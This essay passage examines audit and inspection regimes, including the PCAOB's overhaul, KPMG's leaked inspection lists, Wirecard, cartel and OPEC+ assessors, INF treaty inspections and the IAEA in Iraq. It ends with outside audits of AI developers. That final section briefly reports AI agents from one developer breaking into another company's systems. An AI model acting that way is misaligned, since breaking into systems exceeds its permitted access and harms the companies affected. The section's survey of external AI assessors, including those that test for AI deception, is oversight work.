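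The PCAOB's new board has also dropped almost all the rule-writing projects it inherited (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026) and planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). In September it voted to ease QC 1000, a standard that requires audit firms to build quality control systems around the risks in their own work (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026). The SEC approved the changes in November and kept the standard's starting date of 15 December 2026 (Prickett, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*, 2026).

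Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control systems and use individual audits mainly to check whether those systems work. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that inspectors can learn little about a whole firm from a handful of audits chosen without statistical sampling. Andersen's failure supports his case, because its experts knew the right answers but its system let the Houston partners overrule them. However, by law, criticisms of quality control stay confidential for a year and often permanently. Logothetis promised not to move findings into less visible parts of the reports, but under his plan a firm with a bad system and few inspected audits could still look better to investors than it does now.

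Some critics think the old PCAOB deserved an overhaul. In *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, Christina Ho (2026), a board member from 2021, accuses it of unchecked spending, inefficient inspections and misplaced enforcement priorities. The SEC has set up a unit to investigate accounting and audit quality, and Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* (2026) predicts that it will bring more investigations. The unit could replace some of the PCAOB's enforcement but not its routine inspections, which can catch poor audits before anyone suspects a particular company.

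An oversight body can lose its independence even if it takes nothing from the firms it inspects. Audit firms don't fund the PCAOB, but one agency, the SEC, controls its budget and its members' jobs, so a firm that can't influence the inspectors may still be able to influence the SEC.

### The KPMG leak

Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG cheated on its inspections with help from people at the PCAOB. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013. According to Institutional Investor's *SEC*, KPMG tried to improve its results by hiring Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm, and he copied the board's planning files to his own computer before leaving the board.

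Cynthia Holder, another inspections leader, followed Sweet to KPMG in 2015. Prosecutors said she had passed information to the firm while still at the PCAOB and later got more from a former colleague (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*). That colleague, Jeffrey Wada, allegedly hoped KPMG would hire him too.

KPMG learned from the lists which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. After getting the 2016 list, KPMG staff reviewed and revised the papers for some of those audits, although the firm had already signed its opinions. The SEC found that the revisions substantially improved KPMG's inspection results that year. An investor comparing deficiency rates would have concluded that KPMG's audits were improving. The scheme ended in early 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported it and the firm told its regulators.

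KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicit use of PCAOB data and for cheating by its auditors on internal training exams (SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019)). In 2022 the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved in the data misuse. It was the largest fine the PCAOB had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

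The criminal cases ultimately failed. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of fraud in March 2019. An appeals court later held, in an unrelated case, that a regulator's confidential information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. Prosecutors then conceded that they had misread that law (Going Concern's *Turns Out the Secret PCAOB Inspection List Isn’t Intangible Property*), and in December 2023 the appeals court sent the two cases back for dismissal (Rollins (2023), in *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec*). By early 2024 a judge had begun vacating convictions and guilty pleas, and Holder, Sweet and two other KPMG partners eventually had theirs vacated.

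As with Andersen's shredding, the reversals were based on what the law covered and did not establish that the leak never happened. They also exposed a gap, because if a regulator's inspection list isn't property, prosecutors need a different law to punish someone for stealing one.

In 2022 Britain's audit regulator fined KPMG £14.4 million because its staff had given inspectors false documents, including minutes written after the fact, during reviews of two audits. One of the audits was of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. Inspectors rely on the auditor's papers much as auditors rely on the client's, so inspectors need to verify independently when the auditor's papers were created.

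### How long BF Borgers lasted

BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, audited hundreds of American companies, including Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the SEC shut the firm down after finding that it had ignored auditing standards in work that went into more than 1,500 public filings between January 2021 and June 2023. Staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work, and had recorded planning meetings that never took place.

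The firm paid $12 million and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, paid $2 million, without admitting the findings. Both accepted permanent bans from auditing listed companies, so their clients suddenly had to find new auditors.

BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB, whose inspectors had reported serious deficiencies in its audits before the SEC banned it. But even a damning inspection report does not stop a firm from signing audit opinions. Only disciplinary action does, and the ban came more than three years after the first of the audits in the SEC's case. Clients could stay with the firm until then, and a company that wants a cheap and undemanding auditor may even prefer one with a bad inspection record.

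### Germany's overseers and Wirecard

German regulators had plenty of warnings about Wirecard and at first acted against the people giving them. In February 2019, after the Financial Times reported on suspicious accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office, the financial regulator BaFin banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they can profit from exposing a fraud. BaFin had never protected a single company in this way, and many investors took the ban as a sign that the accusations were false. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

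BaFin had reason to be suspicious, because short sellers sometimes spread false rumours. But it could have investigated both the short sellers and Wirecard equally hard, and for a long time it mostly left others to check Wirecard's accounts.

That somebody was the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body that examined listed companies' accounts in the first instance. BaFin formed a second tier. It could ask FREP to examine a company, but could take over only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. After the collapse, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed how the two had handled Wirecard. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) describes a system in which each tier could assume that the other would deal with fraud:

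- FREP did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination at the time, despite critical press reports, and BaFin did not ask it to.
- FREP did examine the 2014 accounts, which came up in its routine rotation, but paid too little attention to what customers owed Wirecard and to whistleblowers' claims.
- The two bodies extended a later examination to Wirecard's partner business only in October 2019, although newspapers had raised serious doubts about it early that year.
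- BaFin could not properly judge FREP's work, partly because confidentiality rules limited what the two could tell each other.
- Even within BaFin, the team responsible for accounts sometimes missed press articles and complaints that should have alarmed it.

ESMA judged that both bodies had enough skilled staff, so a bigger budget alone would probably not have helped. It was more worried about BaFin's independence. BaFin often reported to the finance ministry on Wirecard in detail, sometimes before it acted, though ESMA saw no concrete evidence that ministers had interfered. Some of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not know what shares its staff owned.

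Ralf Bose, the head of APAS, which inspects German auditors, told the parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 that he had bought Wirecard shares that April and sold them at a loss in May, while APAS was looking into EY's audits. The government removed him. Since he lost money, he probably wasn't exploiting secret knowledge of a fraud, but someone who owns a company's shares has a reason to hope that its auditor did nothing wrong.

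BaFin's president lost his job in January 2021, and a reform law took effect that July. It abolished the two-tier system from 2022 and made BaFin solely responsible for examining accounts. BaFin gained the power to demand information from auditors and other outsiders and, with a court order, to search premises. Its staff may no longer trade in the shares of companies it supervises. The law also required listed companies to have an audit committee. These changes directly address the confusion that ESMA found, but they cannot guarantee that BaFin will take the next critic seriously, because filing a complaint against journalists was BaFin's own choice under the old system.

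### Britain's postponed regulator

Carillion's collapse led the British government to commission a review of its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. In December 2018 the reviewer, John Kingman, recommended replacing the council with a new body, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. He thought the council was too close to the firms it oversaw and had too little legal power. It relied partly on voluntary payments from companies and could not discipline directors who were not accountants, even though directors are responsible for the accounts.

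Successive governments accepted the main idea and then postponed it. Ministers published detailed plans in 2021 and promised a draft bill in 2024, but in January 2026 the government dropped it, citing the burden on business. The government still intended to give the existing council a firmer legal basis when Parliament had time.

British auditors were still supervised during the delay. In 2023 the council fined KPMG £21 million over its Carillion audits, a British record. But the delay fits a pattern in which scandals create support for strict oversight, the support fades within a few years, and companies that expect to pay for the oversight keep lobbying against it. The United States acted within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy, and it has spent part of the past two years reconsidering the oversight it created.

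### Whether inspections improve audits

Inspectors choose risky audits, so researchers can't simply compare inspected audits with uninspected ones. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) instead compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States need a PCAOB-registered auditor, but some countries, including China, refused to let the PCAOB's inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

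Countries that refuse inspectors may also differ from others in ways such as how strictly they enforce company law. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) avoided this problem by studying only the United States, where inspections began at different times for different auditors and their clients' financial years ended in different months. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's profit announcements once its auditor came under the new system, so investors apparently trusted the figures more. Their trust doesn't prove that the figures had improved, but it is some evidence, because they were risking their own money.

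In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that auditors with higher rates of inspection deficiencies in their internal control audits later gave more adverse opinions on controls to clients whose accounts contained misstatements. Audit fees also rose because of the additional work. In earlier research (2011), DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms had left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and that they tended to be worse than those that stayed.

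These studies point in the same direction, and the evidence for inspections is stronger than the evidence for rotating audit firms. But they mostly cover the PCAOB's first decade or so, when inspections were new and auditors were learning what inspectors wanted, so they can't show whether a smaller, friendlier PCAOB would have the same effect. Progress elsewhere has been uneven. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports on a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, which found that problems had generally declined since 2014 but that the share of listed-company audits with at least one finding had risen since 2022.

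### Damages and caps

A regulator's fine goes to the state or a public fund and rarely reflects what investors lost. Investors who sue can claim their whole loss, so lawsuits are potentially a much stronger threat to auditors. They also don't depend on a regulator being willing to act.

Many countries deliberately weaken the threat of liability. When Wirecard collapsed, German law capped an auditor's liability for a listed company's audit at €4 million unless the auditor had acted with intent. That was about 0.2% of the missing cash alone, which came to €1.9 billion. A 2021 reform raised the cap to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removed it for gross negligence. The new rules don't apply to EY's audits of Wirecard, so those suing EY have had good reason to try to prove intent.

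A liability cap does the most harm by weakening auditors' incentive to look for problems. Suppose extra checks on a client's cash would cost an auditor €200,000 and cut the chance of carelessly missing an enormous fraud from 3% to 1%. Under a €4 million cap, the checks would save the auditor an expected €80,000 in damages, which is less than they cost. Under a €16 million cap, they would save an expected €320,000, enough to justify the cost. Neither cap formally protects an auditor who knowingly hides a fraud, but either may do so in practice, because someone has to prove what the auditor knew, and an auditor who avoided looking closely leaves little evidence of intent.

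The United States has no such cap, but investors who sue under its main law against securities fraud must show that the auditor acted intentionally or recklessly. Since 1995, auditors who did not knowingly break the law have generally had to pay only for their own share of the damage. Before then, an auditor could have to pay for all of it if the company was bankrupt and its managers had no money.

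Supporters of liability caps argue that insurers won't cover claims of several billion euros, so one lawsuit could bankrupt a large firm. The European Commission accepted this in 2008 and recommended that member states limit auditors' liability. Unlimited liability also deters less than it seems to, since a firm can't lose more than it has. These arguments support having a cap, but they don't justify one as low as €4 million for firms that earn billions.

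Andersen's collapse also made prosecutors and regulators more cautious. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters in the United States. Prosecutors agreed not to put the firm on trial in return for $456 million and reforms. The attorney general explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. If KPMG had failed, large companies would have had three firms to choose from, some already disqualified by consulting work. APAS later faced a similar problem with EY, and it banned the firm from taking on new listed clients but let it keep its existing ones.

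Regulators can avoid this difficulty by punishing the people responsible, because barring a partner doesn't deprive any company of an auditor. On the figures used earlier, a bar that ends a partner's career ten years early would cost her $10 million, a hundred times what Marcello paid.

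## Auditors that rivals have relied on

Investors who lose money on a false audit can sue, and a regulator can ban the auditor. A rival usually has weaker remedies, and a rival state may have no court that could help it. Even so, chemical producers in an illegal cartel, oil exporters, and the United States and the Soviet Union have all relied on outside checks of their rivals.

### The rival as relying party

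A rival suspects the auditor as well as the auditee, because the auditee may have chosen the auditor or, if it is a government, may be able to threaten the auditor's staff. The auditee, in turn, fears that the auditor secretly favours the rival and will exaggerate a problem. Ordinary companies rarely have this fear about their auditors.

False reassurance may also do a rival much more harm than it does an investor. Suppose a relying party can either act on a certificate or pay for precautions that fully protect it. Relying on the certificate makes sense only if

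q × D < C

where q is the chance that the claim is false despite the certificate, D is the damage from acting on a false claim, and C is the cost of the precautions. In an earlier example, a clean opinion left a chance of about 7% that a company's accounts contained a material falsehood. A lender that could lose €10 million, and could protect itself for €1 million, can accept any chance below 10%, so the opinion is good enough. A state that could lose €10 billion, and could protect itself for €100 million, can accept only a chance below 1%. The same opinion is of almost no use to it.

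A more thorough audit would lower q, but it would also expose more of the auditee's secrets to the auditor. A competitor, unlike an investor, could use a company's customer list to take its customers. An auditee that expects its secrets to leak will therefore refuse the thorough audit that its rival needs.

### The cartel's bookkeeper

From 1971 to 1999 Europe's main producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, illegally fixed prices and divided up a market worth about €250 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) calls it the longest-lasting cartel the Commission had uncovered. Each producer had a quota and could gain by secretly exceeding it while the others held back, and because the cartel was illegal, the others could not take a cheat to court.

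The cartel's members gave part of the checking to a Swiss company called Fides until 1993, when the Zurich consultancy AC-Treuhand took over. AC-Treuhand described the process in the Court of First Instance's *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008). The producers reported their sales in tonnes, and a subcontractor audited those figures every three to six months for each type of product. AC-Treuhand then calculated the size of the market and each producer's share. Until 1995 or 1996, it also calculated how far each producer had strayed from its quota and sent the results to the members. When a producer strayed, the cartel arranged compensation or moved customers from one producer to another, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003).

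AC-Treuhand worked under contracts with all three main producers. Unlike in an ordinary company audit, each producer was audited and also relied on the audits of the other two. A lenient auditor that let one producer cheat would also have exposed it to cheating by the other two. No producer could replace AC-Treuhand with a more lenient auditor unless the others agreed.

The producers had other reasons to accept the firm. It sold no peroxides, so it could not use what it learned to compete with them. By its own account, it gave each producer market statistics that showed the market total and that producer's own sales and share, without any competitor's figures, prices or customers. The firm also helped hide the cartel. It kept papers with the agreed market shares on its premises, and it repaid the travel costs of people who attended meetings so that the trips left no trace in their employers'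 books.

A relying party can learn a limited amount from the statistics without seeing a competitor's figures. Suppose Producer A has a quota of 40% and learns that its share is 37%. It knows that the other two exceeded their combined quota by three percentage points, but it can't tell which of them cheated. To find out, it needs the list of deviations, and anyone with that list and the quotas can work out every competitor's share. The members evidently thought the list was worth that loss of secrecy, since their founding agreements provided for it.

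Cartels seem to find sales easier to check than prices. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, reviewed about 20 European Commission decisions and found that members monitored prices but paid more attention to sales. Trucks leaving a factory are harder to hide than a discount agreed in private. Some cartels also made members that had sold too much buy goods from those that had sold too little.

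It is unclear how much the peroxide producers relied on AC-Treuhand in the later years. The firm told the court that after 1993 the producers exchanged sales and price figures by fax and in working groups run by Akzo, the largest producer. If so, they came to prefer details from one another to a neutral party's totals. AC-Treuhand had an obvious reason to play down its role, and it accused Akzo of exaggerating that role to protect Akzo's own immunity from fines. The court found that AC-Treuhand had knowingly and actively helped the cartel but didn't settle exactly how much.

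The cartel collapsed in 1999 because its members could not agree on new quotas. Accurate sales figures had let them see who was breaking the agreement, but not work out what a fair one would be. Early in 2000 Akzo confessed to the Commission and escaped a fine. The Commission fined the others nearly €70 million in total but AC-Treuhand only €1,000, because punishing a consultancy for its part in a cartel was a fairly new idea.

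AC-Treuhand had done similar work for producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. Those producers met on its premises every month for one product and every quarter for another, according to the European Commission (2009). They also paid the firm to moderate their disputes, and it received two fines of €174,000 each, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. The European Court of Justice upheld the fines in 2015. The firm's work benefited the producers that relied on it, but their customers paid higher prices as a result.

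### Assessing how much oil OPEC+ members can pump

OPEC+, which joins the oil exporters' organisation OPEC with allies led by Russia, also sets quotas, but openly. The quotas depend partly on how much each member could produce, and for years members bargained over those capacity figures. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after a disagreement about its quota. In 2025 OPEC+ asked its secretariat to design a way to measure each country's maximum sustainable capacity, according to Economy Middle East's *OPEC establishes new mechanism for evaluating maximum sustainable production capacity*. *OPEC+ set to strengthen its hand* (Ul-Haq, 2026) describes this as a shift from politically negotiated figures to an "audit-driven system".

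A lot of money depends on the result. Suppose members can pump 40 million barrels a day in total, want to sell 30 million, and share the sales in proportion to capacity. A country with a true capacity of 4 million gets a quota of 3 million. If it persuades the assessor that it can pump 4.4 million, its quota rises by about 267,000 barrels a day, worth about $16 million a day at $60 a barrel. The other members' quotas fall by the same total. Each country therefore wants the assessor to be generous to it but strict with everyone else.

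OPEC+ planned to appoint DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a petroleum consultancy in Dallas, for 19 of its 22 members, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The secretariat later confirmed that it had picked an American firm but did not name it, because it had not yet signed the contract, Argus reported. Russia, Iran and Venezuela were under American sanctions and objected to an American assessor. Sanctions might have made the work hard for an American firm anyway. OPEC+ therefore ended up with three arrangements:

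| Members | How OPEC+ planned to assess capacity |
|---|---|
| 19 members not under American sanctions | One American consulting firm |
| Russia and Venezuela | A firm from outside the United States |
| Iran | Average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by outside sources such as Argus |

These exceptions got every member to accept the system, but they make the results harder to compare. If the firm assessing Russia is a little more generous than the American firm, Russia gains at the expense of the other members. Iran's figure measures what it pumped rather than what it could have pumped, so Iran has a reason to produce as much as possible in those three months. The figure could also be too low if sanctions stop Iran from selling the oil.

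Members that accept an assessor still need to agree on exactly what it will measure, because the choice of definition affects the result. When the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, adopted new definitions and more recent information, its estimate of OPEC's capacity for 2025 rose by 370,000 barrels a day, which is more than the invented country gained by exaggerating.

DeGolyer and MacNaughton had also helped to audit the oil reserves of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, before Aramco sold shares to the public in 2019. That expertise is useful, but a member whose quota depends on Saudi Arabia's figure might worry that the firm wants more work from Aramco. Because the secretariat hires the assessor for the group, a single country can't dismiss the firm for a low estimate, but it could still stop giving the firm other work.

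According to BOE Report, OPEC+ scheduled the assessments for January to September 2026 and will use the results to set quotas from 2027. Iran's figure had to come later because it depends on output through October. Exporters that distrust one another have agreed on who should assess them, but they won't have to obey the results until the new quotas take effect in 2027. When OPEC+ approved the plan, the United Arab Emirates wanted a higher target to match its increased capacity, while some African members' capacity had fallen, according to a report carried on DeGolyer and MacNaughton's own website. A government that receives a low figure may choose to leave, as Angola did.

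### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

American investors own shares in Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and audit firms in China and Hong Kong check many of those companies' accounts. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, must inspect these firms if their clients are listed in the United States. More than 50 other jurisdictions allowed its inspections, but China refused for over a decade, mainly because audit papers might contain state secrets and it did not want a foreign regulator exercising powers on its territory.

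In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. It required the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government was preventing it from inspecting audit firms "completely". If the obstruction lasted three years in a row, shares in those firms' clients could no longer be traded in the United States.

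The PCAOB made that finding against China and Hong Kong in 2021. It covered 15 audit firms with more than 160 listed clients, together worth about $1.5 trillion, according to the law firm Davis Polk. China could still refuse access, but Chinese companies would now lose their American investors if it did.

On 26 August 2022 the United States and China signed an agreement on inspecting audit firms based in China. The law firm Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* calls it the most detailed and prescriptive agreement the PCAOB had reached with any foreign jurisdiction. American inspectors would choose which firms and audits to examine, without consulting Chinese officials. They could see complete audit papers with nothing blacked out, keep the information they needed, and interview the auditors. China also won some protection for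 its secrets. The Americans would receive the papers through Chinese regulators, who would take part in the interviews, and inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive items, such as personal data.

Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, warned that the agreement was "merely a step in the process", National Law Review reported. The PCAOB sent 32 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. They inspected eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. The audited companies included types that China had previously kept off limits, such as large state-owned enterprises, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB uncovers problems in first China and Hong Kong inspections*.

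The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG's audits and in three of PwC's four. The Accountant reported that Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said such high rates were normal for first inspections in a country. Eight audits are too few to judge either firm, but the results suggest nobody had staged the inspection, since officials who could steer the Americans towards harmless files would probably have produced better results. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China, which reset the three-year clock.

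The access soon led to penalties as well as inspection reports. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because their staff had cheated on internal training exams.

Under the arrangement, a company can still avoid American inspection by leaving the American market and giving up its American investors, and the inspectors cannot prevent this. That option was open to the companies with the most sensitive papers. Two weeks before the agreement, five Chinese state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange.

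Access still depends on the delisting threat. Congress strengthened it at the end of 2022 by shortening the period of blocked inspections that triggers delisting from three years to two, and the PCAOB can reverse its finding whenever China obstructs an inspection. The threat works only if China also believes that cooperation will keep its companies listed, because officials who expect to lose the listings anyway have less reason to open the files. In April 2025, during a trade dispute, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to rule out removing Chinese companies from American exchanges, although the PCAOB had not accused China of obstruction again. The recent upheaval at the PCAOB could also make it less willing to pursue difficult inspections abroad.

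### PwC and Evergrande

The Chinese property developer Evergrande defaulted on foreign bonds in 2021 and later collapsed under about $300 billion of debt. PwC, its auditor for more than a decade, did not resign until January 2023. In March 2024 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) accused Evergrande of a $78 billion fraud over two years, according to Deccan Herald's *Beijing suspends PwC's China unit for six months in record penalty*. Li (2024) reported that Evergrande's main subsidiary, Hengda, inflated its sales by 350 billion yuan in 2020 alone, or 78.5% of the total.

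Hengda could book the sale of a flat as revenue once the flat was ready for the buyer, so PwC had to check whether buildings were finished. The CSRC found that 88% of PwC's records of visits to building sites in 2019 and 2020 were untrue. Some projects that PwC had treated as finished were still "vacant ground" when inspectors later visited, according to Accounting Today's *China levies record penalty on PwC over Evergrande fraud*.

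China's finance ministry went further, saying PwC's mainland firm and its Guangzhou branch had known of material misstatements in the accounts for 2018 to 2020 and issued false reports, according to The Jakarta Post's *China hits PwC with six-month ban and large fine in record penalty* (2024). If so, PwC's main fault was a reporting failure, as at Enron, and the fictitious site visits partly served to hide it. In September 2024 the ministry suspended the firm for six months and closed the Guangzhou branch, and the two regulators fined it 441 million yuan, about $62 million. PwC dismissed six partners, and its head in China resigned, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The regulators had some interest in blaming an auditor for a collapse that embarrassed the government, but the dismissals suggest that PwC did not consider the findings baseless.

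American access to Chinese audit files did nothing to expose Evergrande's fraud. The misstatements came before the first inspections, and the PCAOB had no right to examine Evergrande's audit because the company's shares traded in Hong Kong. PwC's Hong Kong firm, which had signed the opinion on the parent company, was one of the two firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022. Foreigners held roughly $20 billion of Evergrande's dollar bonds. A foreign investor who read about the new inspections might have felt safer about PwC's Chinese clients in general, although inspectors could examine only the audits of those with American listings.

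Wider access might not have helped much either, because PCAOB inspectors work from the auditor's files. A well-written note saying that a tower was finished would have looked convincing to inspectors in Hong Kong, and someone had to visit the building site to discover that the tower did not exist. Chinese regulators had the power to send someone but did so only after the company had failed.

### Inspectors at each other's missile plants

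In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side sent its own inspectors rather than hiring an auditor. An American inspector had no reason to be lenient with a Soviet factory to win more work there, so the usual causes of auditor capture hardly applied.

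The inspections were frequent and intrusive. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That comes to 185 over 13 years. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans went to Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah.

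The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and that looked similar in its container. American inspectors watched the plant's gates instead of its production lines. They measured vehicles leaving the plant and could examine any large enough to carry a banned missile. This gave the Americans the information they needed while letting the Soviets keep their manufacturing methods secret.

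Even this caused a quarrel in March 1990, when the Soviets moved three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides still disagreed about how to use the new scanner. They settled the matter within weeks. American and Soviet treaties set up joint committees for such disputes. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes these committees and the satellites that each side used to watch the other. A government could check its inspectors' reports against satellite photographs that the other side had not supplied, just as an auditor can check a company's accounts by writing to its bank.

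The United States and the Soviet Union had also tested a measuring method together. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviets had "likely" broken it. Neither side could be sure how well it could measure the other's explosions from far away. In 1987 they agreed to measure an explosion at each other's test sites with their own instruments, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018). The tests took place the next year and helped bring the treaty into force in 1990. Because the two countries had agreed on how to measure, they had much less room to argue about the results.

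Some inspectors who lived beside a factory for years made lasting friends among their hosts, and a few married Soviet interpreters, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Auditor rotation rules aim to prevent this kind of familiarity. But there is no sign that the marriages affected what the inspectors reported. They recorded lengths and weights, which leave less room for a friendly interpretation than the value of a loan, and they worked in teams that answered to a suspicious government.

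Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, although Americans stayed at Votkinsk for some years under another treaty. *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (Arms Control Association, 2001) describes the handover. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In January 2019 the Russian army invited foreign officers to look at the missile's container and launcher, but the United States and several allies stayed away, arguing that a display could not show how far a missile flies. The United States left the INF Treaty that August.

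The INF inspections therefore worked while they lasted, at the factories and bases they covered. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) gives the American government's account of concerns about Moscow's compliance since 1984. Ford was a senior official in that government. Washington had evidence about the cruise missile from its own intelligence services but could not publish much of it without revealing how it was collected. Allies such as Germany had to rely largely on American assurances.

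### The IAEA and Iraq

Most countries cannot send 30 inspectors to live beside a rival's factory, so they use an international body instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. All its members fund it, so an inspected country can't cut off its funding alone. Its inspectors come from many countries, which makes it harder for any one government to control the findings.

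Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let IAEA inspectors in. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and counted the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the IAEA had never seen. The inspectors had no routine right to visit those places, and Iraq could refuse inspectors it did not like, as any country could under the standard agreement.

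In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA checked the highly enriched fuel for Iraq's research reactors and correctly found all of it in place. But Iraq had already begun a crash programme to turn that fuel into a weapon, and planned to take it after an inspection so it would have months before the next one. The 1991 Gulf War stopped the work. Inspectors with much wider powers later uncovered Iraq's enrichment programme, helped by a defector and American satellite photographs.

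The IAEA's inspectors answered a narrow question accurately, and they were neither bribed nor lazy. But governments that took their answer as proof that Iraq had no bomb programme were badly wrong. This discovery failure was built into the terms of the inspection, because Iraq's own declarations determined where the inspectors would look. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose whether to accept. Those that accept it declare more of their nuclear work and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples.

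The IAEA also became more willing to use intelligence from its members. In 1992 its own samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and American satellite photographs pointed to hidden waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites. The IAEA could not prove what was there, but it reported the refusal, so other governments at least knew not to feel reassured. EY could have reported Wirecard's missing evidence in the same way.

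Inspectors who rely on intelligence from a country's rivals can be used to spy on that country. After the Gulf War, the United Nations set up a separate commission, UNSCOM, to find Iraq's other banned weapons, with many inspectors on loan from governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, often as an excuse to block them, and the reports gave it some evidence. The United Nations replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

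The new inspectors entered Iraq in late 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, remembering what the IAEA had missed before 1991, did not believe him and invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators searched the country for more than a year and concluded that he had been right.

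## Outside audits of AI developers in 2026

No international body inspects AI companies the way the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. A few small organisations test the most advanced AI models with the developers' permission. In the second half of 2026, the leading American developers promised outsiders much deeper access after AI agents belonging to one of them broke into another company's systems.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is still the fullest survey of outside audits of AI developers, and describes them as of the end of 2025. It covers "frontier" developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess these companies, so they would gain from a bigger market for audits. They have also seen contracts that outsiders rarely see.

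### The assessors and their money

The best-known private assessors are specialists. METR, an American nonprofit, studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by AI models, and SecureBio studies biological risks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments.

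Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside audits of AI developers. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, planned to keep 817 posts even after its recent cuts.

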